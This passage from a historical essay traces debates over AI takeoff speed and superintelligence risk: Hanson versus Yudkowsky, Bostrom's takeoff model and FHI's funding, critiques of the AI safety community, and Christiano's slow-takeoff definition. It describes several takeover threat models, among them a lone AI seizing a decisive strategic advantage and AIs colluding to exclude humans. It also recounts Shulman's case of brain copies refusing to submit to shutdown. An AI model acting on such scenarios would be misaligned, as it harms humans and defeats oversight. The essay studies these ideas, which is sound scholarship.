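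Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that returns would hold up. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and, by his figure, share 95% of their DNA. A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human. Evolution, without foresight, had produced an enormous gain in ability through a modest change in brain size and design. An AI might acquire thousands of times more hardware in minutes, and transistors already switched more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

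To conclude that there would be a single winner, Yudkowsky needed a further premise, that AIs would not be able to trade much of what they learned. The AI projects he knew wrote most of their own code and could not plug in what another project's program had learned. Two programs that both saw an apple, for example, would store what they learned in incompatible forms. Improvements would therefore stay inside the project that made them, and a small team's lead would compound. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement" that might order proteins by post and use them to build its own manufacturing industry. Haggstrom (2013), summarising the debate for outsiders, gives the timescale as perhaps weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky said his argument would also hold if the growth took two years, as long as it stayed local.

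### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary business plan. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools that can each be used to improve the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

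The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this of anyone Hanson knew. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this strong start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

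He expected the same of artificial minds. A mind has an architecture (its basic design) and content (the many separate things it has learned). If ability comes mostly from content, AI developers can copy, share and sell it, and the whole industry may grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind. To win by architecture alone, a project would need a long run of major discoveries. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson guessed that taking over the world would need more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Yudkowsky replied that an AI past the critical point might need only two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, which would supply the rest.

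Hanson also thought the advantage of going first had shrunk over history because innovations had become easier to copy. The first humans displaced their relatives almost completely, since chimpanzees could not acquire useful human genes. He estimated that farming spread about half through farmers taking over territory and half through their neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. The industrial revolution gave northern Europe a large lead, but its firms depended on a wider economy and others could imitate them. He saw no reason why AI should reverse this trend.

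### Growth modes and a two-week economy

Hanson's view of AI drew on an idea he had held for ten years. In June 1998 he posted a message called *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) to the Extropian mailing list, arguing that economic history looked like a sequence of exponential growth modes. The world economy was doubling every 15 years, and within 50 years it might enter a mode with a doubling time of between a month and four years.

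*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) gives the full argument, using estimates of world output over two million years. Until recently most people lived near subsistence, so economic historians can estimate early output from population. Hanson found that a combination of three exponential curves fitted the data well, and he added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

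| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 | 2.3 weeks |

The extrapolation assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of the past three. Industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. The shift from farming to industry made growth 144 times faster, and another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to 2.3 weeks. At that rate, the economy would double almost 23 times in a year and grow nearly seven-million-fold. The 6.3-year figure is shorter than the 15 years in his message because the preferred model treats the shift to industry as incomplete, so the economy has yet to reach its full new speed. A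 simpler model in the same paper starts from 15 years and gives a next doubling time from under three weeks to four years.

The model is much weaker on when this might happen. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many doublings as brain growth did, it would end in 2072. Hanson also fitted the model to data from before 1900 to test how well it predicted the twentieth century. The industrial doubling time was almost the same, at 6.4 years, but the model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold.

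Three speed-ups are a very small sample, and the first involves brain size rather than economic output. There may not even have been separate growth modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to explore whether another mode could follow, but acknowledges that the modern speed-up could have come from continuous acceleration.

Even so, Hanson's forecast was about as strange as Yudkowsky's. He thought the likeliest cause of the next transition was software copies of human brains, which owners could duplicate cheaply and put to work. Wages, jobs and industries would change within a few years. But the two-week doubling would belong to the whole economy, with a great many firms and minds taking part, whereas in Yudkowsky's scenario one machine leaves the economy behind. Hanson therefore combined very rapid change with many actors. (Christiano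 later defined slow takeoff by the economy's doubling times, which makes Hanson's kind of measurement central to the subject.)

### What each man took from his training

Hanson said openly that he relied most on ideas from people who study economic growth. Thousands of researchers had tested those ideas on real economies, while Yudkowsky's concept of optimisation was new and rested on a few very distant events. Yudkowsky recalled that comparing his theory with past growth rates, as Hanson proposed, had seemed like something "only an economist would try to do". Farming, which Hanson counted as one of only three innovations that had transformed human growth, had not crossed Yudkowsky's mind when he was thinking about history's major innovations.

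Yudkowsky reasoned more like a programmer. He modelled his distinction between scientific knowledge and the unchanging brain that produces it on the distinction between a program and the interpreter that runs it. He complained that Hanson filled the future with "little black boxes" that were cheaper than people but otherwise much like them. He thought the interesting question was what would happen once somebody opened a box and redesigned its contents. Hanson replied that economists usually cannot tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs, because they leave out most of the detail on purpose.

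Other premises had little to do with either man's profession. Yudkowsky took the comparison with chimpanzees from evolutionary biology, the chain reaction from the history of physics, and the intelligence explosion from Good. Hanson's growth modes were also outside standard economics. He believed nobody had formally modelled history that way before, and Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. When he criticised Yudkowsky for using untested abstractions, Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's model of an economy run by machines was equally untested.

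Growth theory also doesn't settle whether one AI would win. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. But such models usually describe total output, not how it is divided between firms, so an economist could accept that result and still expect one company to capture most of the gains. Hanson's case against a lone winner depended on how easily innovations spread, and for that he relied on research into innovation and his own reading of history. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's training seems to explain their choice of evidence better than it explains their conclusions.

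### The systemic danger in the debate

Yudkowsky warned about a systemic threat, though one might have expected that warning from the economist. He argued that even if no single AI outran the rest, AIs as a group could leave humans behind and then agree among themselves to cut slow and defenceless humans out of the legal system. This was his fallback in case he was wrong about a single winner, the scenario he discussed in most of his posts.

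Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts during the debate, raised a similar objection to Hanson's economy of copied brains. Suppose millions of copies of one programmer work for a company, and a new programming language makes their skills obsolete. The company will stop paying for the computers they run on, which will kill them. Shulman doubted that the copies would submit peacefully. If their owners could control them well enough to make them submit, somebody could use the same control to build an obedient army and take over the world.

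Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they would hesitate to weaken those rights by robbing or killing humans. He added that economists understood quite well how purely selfish creatures could cooperate. His training led him to focus on institutions, but it also reassured him that they would hold. A community with more economists would therefore not necessarily have worried more about institutional failure. Kulveit and colleagues later disputed the point that reassured Hanson, arguing that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people.

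### What the two men said later

Yudkowsky adopted some of Hanson's language in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for MIRI that closes the ebook. He framed the dispute as one about returns on investment, or how much extra ability a mind gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as explicit curves, so that evidence from human evolution, chess programs and computer chips could rule some of them out. The economist's tools changed how he argued, but he still thought an intelligence explosion likely, which counts against the strong claim that different tools construct different knowledge.

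Hanson did not change his view much either. In a February 2013 post, he granted that AIs' ability to redesign their own minds would be a new factor in growth. But he said that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and overall growth had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. He returned to the subject in 2014.

Neither of them had backed neural networks, the technology that later succeeded. Yudkowsky recalled that when someone asked whether he was using them, he replied, "I think emphatically not." Hanson admired Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering large numbers of facts by hand. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning, which uses large neural networks, scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had suggested in his arguments to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality could be more extreme than he had claimed.

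The evidence so far partly supports both of them. A single language model can do many jobs, which fits Yudkowsky's expectation that broad ability would arrive as a package. But these models acquire that ability from a vast amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's expectation that content would matter, and rival companies have quickly built on one another's published methods. Neither has been proved right on the main point, since no single AI has taken over the world and the world economy does not double every few weeks.

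### One pair and its neighbours

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed in age as well as discipline, but comparing them at the same age partly rules out age as an explanation for their disagreement. Hanson published his scenario of competing brain copies in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994, when he was 34 or 35. Yudkowsky was about the same age in 2013 and still defended a local takeoff. This comparison doesn't rule out a generational difference, since Hanson was already an adult when personal computers became common, while Yudkowsky grew up with them.

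Discipline is harder to separate from temperament. By 1988, while still a computer researcher, Hanson was working on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He may have become an economist because he already liked market explanations. He said he applied standard methods to unusual topics, while Yudkowsky preferred concepts he had worked out himself. Those habits could have led one man to a university department and the other away from school, and shaped what each believed about AI. Yudkowsky also had a stake in the answer, since his institute existed to deal with the danger. Hanson remarked that a scenario in which a few deep insights decide everything was flattering to "Einstein wannabes".

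Other people in and around the debate fit the pattern only loosely. The economist James Miller expected governments to spend trillions on a race to build the first artificial minds, in which the United States and China would each take risks for fear of losing. Hanson grouped him with Yudkowsky and Shulman for assuming that everyone would behave as if in a total war. Shulman used economic arguments to defend a takeover by the leading project, and objected when Hanson implied that he did not know the subject. On Hanson's side, his colleague Garett Jones, an economist who studied intelligence and growth, liked Hanson's paper on machine intelligence.

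Computer scientists were divided as well. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman had concluded before the two met that general AI would barely work until all its parts were in place, and would then make a leap as dramatic as the one from chimpanzees to humans. Douglas Lenat was better qualified than almost anyone to judge self-improving software, since he had written EURISKO, the AI system whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected. But Lenat decided that EURISKO was limited mainly by a lack of knowledge, and went on to build Cyc. Hanson pointed out that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky.

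These are only a handful of people, and several of their views come secondhand from one of the debaters, but they suggest that neither profession reliably led its members to one side. Most economists and AI researchers had never considered the question. An economics blogger at Econlib agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would be gradual and decentralised, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. On that point Hanson was closer to Yudkowsky than to his fellow economist, most likely because both men had belonged to the Extropian circle.

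## Oxford philosophers, donors and the spread of the superintelligence scenario

Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky held their debate, began in November 2006 as a project of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Nick Bostrom had founded the institute the year before, when he was 32, and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. FHI brought the superintelligence scenario from mailing lists and blogs into academic journals and eventually onto the bestseller lists.

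### A small institute in a philosophy faculty

Much of what is known about FHI's staff comes from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg (2024), who wrote it and was on the staff, warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He describes a group drawn from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, with Robin Hanson among its outside associates. K. Eric Drexler, whose ideas about nanotechnology had excited the Extropians, joined in 2011. Just before the 2020 pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. The early institute partly brought an existing transhumanist circle into a university, since Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and Sandberg had all been active in it.

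University rules narrowed the group further. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and Sandberg reports that appointing senior staff from another discipline was nearly impossible. The university also insisted on conventional academic careers, which practically blocked FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups.

FHI also filtered its own staff. It hired people for two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, which in Sandberg's view left those who truly loved the work. Nobody has shown that this removed people who doubted the superintelligence scenario, but an institute that replaces most of its staff every few years can easily end up with people who share its director's sense of what matters.

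### A definition and some arithmetic

Philosophers trained in the analytic tradition spend much of their time defining terms precisely and following arguments to conclusions that may seem strange. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) introduced the usual definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction, before FHI was founded. The paper grew out of a talk at a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute, as Bostrom explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios* when he posted it.

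Bostrom divided existential risks into four groups. "Bangs" are sudden disasters. In a "crunch", people survive but can never progress much further. In a "shriek", some narrow power, such as a flawed superintelligence or a totalitarian government, achieves nearly all its goals and nobody else does. In a "whimper", competition slowly erodes whatever people value, so the founding paper did include a systemic threat model. Bostrom also ranked the bangs roughly by probability, putting the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

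Expected-value reasoning gave these dangers their priority. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom applied this to the number of people who could live if humanity settled in space. If the resources within reach would last a billion years, delaying settlement by ten million years would lose 1% of that future, which is as much as raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point would gain. Someone who wants to maximise expected value should therefore accept a delay of ten million years to make survival one percentage point more likely.

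He used smaller numbers in 2013. If the Earth alone can support 10¹⁶ future lives, then reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 100 million lives in expectation.

By this arithmetic, a machine takeover matters no more than a slow decline if both are permanent. But permanent losses matter far more than recoverable ones, so a hostile superintelligence ranks far above a plague with survivors, and a decade of mass unemployment hardly counts. Anyone making the case for a systemic danger must also argue that nobody could reverse it later, which is harder when the danger unfolds over decades in full view.

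According to Sandberg, FHI researchers used rough numbers to show that one consideration outweighed another by many orders of magnitude, so that even large errors would not change the answer. He says they also expected the most important problem to be many times more important than the next. People who think this way have a reason to concentrate on one danger instead of spreading their effort.

Bostrom's other contribution was the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. A good singleton could end wars and arms races that rivals cannot end by themselves, but there would be no rivals left to stop a bad one. The concept gave the lone superintelligence scenario a clear end state and made it seem decisive who reached that state first.

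### What a more mixed group expected in 2008

FHI's first major project, funded with European Union money, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, not on AI. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković in 2008, included chapters on supervolcanoes, asteroids, exploding stars, climate change, pandemics, physics experiments, nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarianism. The contributors included a Nobel laureate in physics, an American judge and specialists in arms control. Yudkowsky wrote the only chapter about AI, so the book's wide range of experts did not produce a range of views on how AI might cause a catastrophe.

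FHI held a conference on the same subject in Oxford that July and asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in a short technical report, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
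| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

AI ranks behind war, nanotechnology weapons, engineered pandemics and nuclear war as a way for a billion people to die, but ties for first as a cause of extinction. The median for AI is the same at both thresholds, as if participants thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The median for an engineered pandemic falls from 10% to 2%. The LessWrong surveys, which set the threshold at 90% dead, fit this pattern. Bostrom's definition directs attention to extinction, the outcome for which AI ranks highest.

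The result is weak evidence that the argument could persuade people outside the early AI risk groups. Many participants had spent their careers on other hazards, but all of them had chosen to attend an FHI conference where Yudkowsky spoke. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the numbers with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers. Some of these may have meant zero, in which case omitting them would have raised the medians for the most speculative dangers. Nanotechnology weapons were at the top of the table, which also suggests that the participants were closer to Drexler's circle than to most scientists. The report did not separate the answers by profession.

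### The takeoff equation

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. According to Sandberg, the chapter on AI soon grew too large, and it became *Superintelligence* (2014). By then the institute had made AI its main subject. It circulated an early manuscript at its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers over the next two years.

At the centre of the book is a simple model of how quickly a machine's intelligence might grow. Call the intelligence *I*. Optimisation power, *O*, is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the machine. Recalcitrance, *R*, is how hard the machine is to improve. Then

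*dI/dt = O / R*

so the rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. At first people supply most of the effort. Bostrom calls the point at which the machine itself begins to supply most of it the "crossover". After that, a natural simplification is that effort grows in proportion to intelligence, so *O = cI*, where *c* is a constant.

If recalcitrance also stays constant, at *k*, then *dI/dt = (c/k)I* and intelligence grows exponentially. The solution is *I = I₀e^(ct/k)*, where *I₀* is the intelligence at crossover. If *c/k* is 1 per year, intelligence doubles about every eight months and reaches 2.7 times its starting level after a year.

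Now suppose each gain makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, *R = k/I*. The equation becomes *dI/dt = (c/k)I²*. Dividing both sides by *I²* and integrating gives

*1/I = 1/I₀ − ct/k*

The right-hand side reaches zero when *t = k/(cI₀)*, at which point *I* is infinite. With the same starting numbers, intelligence doubles after six months, again three months later and again six weeks after that, which is far faster than exponential growth, and the formula gives infinity at one year. Physical limits would stop the growth before then, so the infinity only means that the model stops applying.

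If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, *R = kI*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes, and in 2014 nobody had measured that for a machine near human level. Bostrom gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be low. Programmers might be one insight away from success, a machine that had just learned to read well might absorb a library, or its owners might buy it more computers. He concluded that a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, was less likely than one lasting from minutes to a few years.

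The equation need not apply to a single machine. If *I* stands for the ability of the whole AI industry, the same curves could describe Hanson's economy of many competing firms. Bostrom's scenario of a lone winner depended on a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one project to take complete control of the world. To judge whether a project could gain one, he compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competitors, such as the four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bomb tests. If rivals are typically months or years behind and the takeoff lasts a few days, the leader will finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom also thought that an AI with such a lead would be more likely to use it than a human government, which has to deal with its own laws, factions and doubts.

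The book also has a chapter on worlds with many powers, and its forecasts are grim. Bostrom compares workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s once machines could do their work. Wages might fall below what a person needs to live on. Competition might eventually favour minds with no consciousness, leaving a technically brilliant economy with nobody to enjoy it, which he calls "a Disneyland without children". The chapter drew heavily on Hanson's work, and through it many readers of the most influential book on the lone superintelligence scenario also came across a systemic one. The systemic scenario was later neglected, but not because nobody had thought of it.

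### Which came first, the money or the scenario?

At the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the emphasis on superintelligence mostly came before donors' grants, as the sums in Sandberg show. If donors had determined that emphasis, it should have come after the grants.

| Period | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin, through Oxford's Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
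| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's first grants | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while the Martin School was FHI's main supporter. James Martin saw the century as a crucial period with many interlocking problems, so he was not paying for work on just one scenario. In the early years, staff complained that a shortage of private money forced them to apply for academic grants and do work they considered less important. Later donors made it easier for them to study what they already wanted to.

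The most revealing funding came from the insurer Amlin, which wanted to know whether a flaw in the few catastrophe models that all insurers relied on could bring down many companies at once. The collaboration produced a scoring system for such systemic risks in 2015, but Sandberg recalls that the subject was "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute took it over. Similarly, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known study of which jobs machines could take came out of a programme connected with FHI, and the work then continued elsewhere in Oxford. FHI liked to hand over subjects once they were established, so neither case proves a lack of interest. Still, it had money and people to study two slower dangers involving many actors, and it passed both on while continuing to work on superintelligence.

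### How the scenario spread

Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014. The following January the Future of Life Institute, a charity founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about AI's long-term dangers. Many prominent researchers signed the institute's open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million. That summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, some of it from Open Philanthropy. The research agenda attached to the letter also covered unemployment, law and autonomous weapons, so the money was not reserved for work on the scenario of a lone superintelligence.

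Open Philanthropy draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who later led it, criticised the Singularity Institute at length in 2012 and advised people not to donate to it. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind about the danger of AI. By then he had also come to know the people who argued that it was dangerous. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Perhaps the arguments persuaded him, but his social ties may also have influenced him, and his case does not show how much each mattered.

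Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant to the Future of Humanity Institute was about three times what the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors together had given the institute in its first decade. Much of the grant went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy restricted and later froze hiring.

Prizes also spread the subject. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the FTX Future Fund, which gave away $132 million in four months in 2022, including about $32 million for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*. The fund also offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI. It collapsed with Bankman-Fried's company that November, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023. One of that contest's two questions asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control over "an AGI system".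 Entrants could defend any number, but someone who feared that people would slowly surrender the economy to thousands of systems would first have had to dispute the question's focus on a single system. LessWrong's surveys, which offered the single option of "unfriendly AI", had the same limitation.

### An ethnography of the field

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues used Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture to examine four ways people in AI safety create and pass on knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one community, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. In his summary of the study, Navaie emphasizes the community's close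 networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, as well as the danger that its members will all come to think alike.

Ahmed described the usual route into the community on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink*. Most recruits she came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They read the blogs, then a small canon of books that included *Superintelligence*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism in Oxford, recommended problems that were important, solvable and neglected, and listed jobs working on them. Some people wore effective altruism clothing but insisted they were not effective altruists and just liked the community. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these ideas without being mocked.

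That account includes both selection and socialisation, but it does not show how much either contributed. The disciplines suggest that the ideas appealed to particular kinds of student, and the students' wish for company may explain why they stayed and how their views might have converged. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe a single community, so they had no comparison group, and they did not record what members believed before they joined. Ahmed also told Overthink that the team began with the FTX Future Fund, a donor, which made the study likely to find that donors were important.

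Ahmed is also a critic of the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she objects that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms and that roughly a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from AI safety. She thinks this misleads readers about what most experts believe. Her evidence shows how far the ideas have spread, and a sympathetic observer could cite it as a success.

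### Donors' tastes and members' backgrounds

Funding has become very concentrated. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Donors with ties to effective altruism also fund much of the training for new researchers. When so few people decide who gets paid to work in a field full time, their preferences probably explain more about its current emphasis than the average age or sex of its members does.

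Donations explain the spread of the superintelligence scenario better than its origin. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had settled on superintelligence before the largest donors arrived, and Musk, Tallinn and Karnofsky all encountered the scenario through people who already believed it. Donors have also not funded only its most extreme version. Ahmed observed that people who are surest of disaster and want to stop AI development altogether are not especially well funded. Open Philanthropy's support for FHI also coincided with the growth of an AI governance team led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, which became the institute's largest team.

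The donor and demographic explanations also overlap. Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried were all men who had made fortunes in technology or finance, and their backgrounds were more like those of LessWrong's readers than those of the public. If people with technical training find the scenario unusually plausible, that will apply to donors as well as readers. Donors influence the field in proportion to their wealth, so a few of them could have more effect on it than thousands of readers.

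The Extropians had already shown that technical young men do not automatically fear superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Young men in general evidently do not share the community's priorities. Sex and age might still affect which few people join, but they cannot have produced the fear of superintelligence without the books, forums and jobs that brought those people together.

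### Dissent from Oxford and Cambridge

The best-known criticism from inside the field is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. It combines the hope of transcending human biology, a moral theory that aims for the greatest total happiness, and the view that the far future matters most. Cremer and Kemp object to building these beliefs into the definition of existential risk because few people hold all three. Defining existential risk as the loss of humanity's "potential" assumes a view of what humanity ought to become.

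Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's tendency to take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Specialists in natural disasters also study how exposed and vulnerable people are and how well they respond, because the same earthquake can kill a few people in one city and thousands in another. Applied to AI, that method would raise questions about institutions long before anyone built a superintelligence. Cremer and Kemp want more varied researchers, and public deliberation about which risks are acceptable.

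They wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some senior colleagues had tried to stop them from publishing the paper, partly for fear that criticism of the main funders' ideas would cost the field its grants. This is their own account, and reviewers may have had honest doubts about the paper's quality. But scholars who fear losing a grant may keep quiet even if no donor has threatened them.

Parts of the critique have good replies. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that people can object to extinction for the sake of those alive now, or out of respect for what earlier generations built, without wanting to fill the galaxy with happy descendants. This weakens the charge that concern about existential risk depends on an unusual moral theory, though Bostrom's enormous numbers still depend on counting future lives. Public deliberation could show how much risk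 people will accept, but not whether recalcitrance rises or falls. In 2022, effective altruists responded to critics by offering $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their own movement.

CSER is a useful comparison because it had so much in common with FHI. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its first executive director. Yet its researchers paid much more attention to ecological damage, climate and how one failure leads to another. In 2018 a group that included Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees and the conservation scientist William Sutherland proposed classifying catastrophes by which vital system fails, how the damage spreads and why people fail to contain it, a scheme that gives no special place to threats from a single malicious agent.

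Tallinn helped to found CSER and also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, so a donor's interest in superintelligence did not dictate what each group studied. Englishness, elite universities and a philosopher among the founders did not dictate it either. CSER differed in the disciplines it hired from, particularly in its links to ecology and conservation, which supports the idea that threat models follow professional training. The difference may also have begun with Rees, who had written about a wide range of dangers long before CSER existed. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, place work like CSER's in a third wave of research on existential risk, after a transhumanist wave and one based on concern for the far future. Both had worked at CSER, and Torres became one of the field's fiercest critics, so their history reflects their own sympathies.

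### Insularity in 2026

People in AI safety now make some of these complaints themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews from 2024, asked 17 experts about the community's mistakes. According to a 2026 article in Transformer, their main answers were that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular. The article also describes a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 where the crowd was mostly male and nearly all white. Its sources wanted the movement to ally with people worried about jobs, surveillance and their children. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees because he fears that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favour of whatever draws a crowd, and would waste the credibility that experts have built up.

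Transformer had earlier described a research world in which colleagues, funders and romantic partners often work in the same few buildings in London and the Bay Area. That makes it easy to share results and work together. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants to a new team, found it much easier to deal with people he already knew than to check strangers. Such closeness also means that the people best placed to notice a shared mistake may have learned the subject from one another. (Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, so its grants do not always buy silence.)

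*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that AI safety has nevertheless widened to include work on technical governance and system safety, partly in response to such critics. System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in whole organisations as well as in single faulty parts.

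## Machine-learning researchers and the turn to gradual and systemic scenarios

The widening began several years before 2026, and some of the people who started it had much the same background as the founders. Paul Christiano studied mathematics at MIT, earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley and joined discussions on LessWrong as a student. He published his case against a fast takeoff in February 2018, when he was in his mid-twenties and working at OpenAI in San Francisco. His example is evidence against the idea that youth, sex, region and a technical education led people to the lone superintelligence scenario.

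But Christiano's daily work was training real systems, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about hypothetical ones. In machine learning, developers choose how to score a system instead of writing out the rules it follows. An automatic procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions of them, until it scores well. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which developers later used to turn language models into chatbots.

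### A takeoff that shows up in the economy

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, a test that anyone could apply to economic statistics. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. World output normally grows by about 3% a year and takes 23 years to double at that rate. If growth rose to 10%, 20%, 35% and 60% in successive years and then reached 100%, output would nearly triple before the first year in which it doubled, so the takeoff would count as slow. If growth stayed at 3% until the year in which output doubled, the takeoff would be fast.

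Many of the takeoffs Christiano called slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. As AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out, Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. He had called one lasting months or years moderate. In these, governments would get a few years' warning, in an economy already changing faster than any in history.

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make than the best version, so somebody will make it first. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would still affect growth and military strength almost as much. So before any system can double the economy in a year, a weaker one should already have raised annual growth to perhaps 50%, and Christiano expected the gap between them to be years rather than months. He thought the history of technology mostly supported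 this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Christiano considered Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his own view. But evolution had never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product of something else. AI developers try to make every version useful, so Christiano expected AI's usefulness to climb more steadily.

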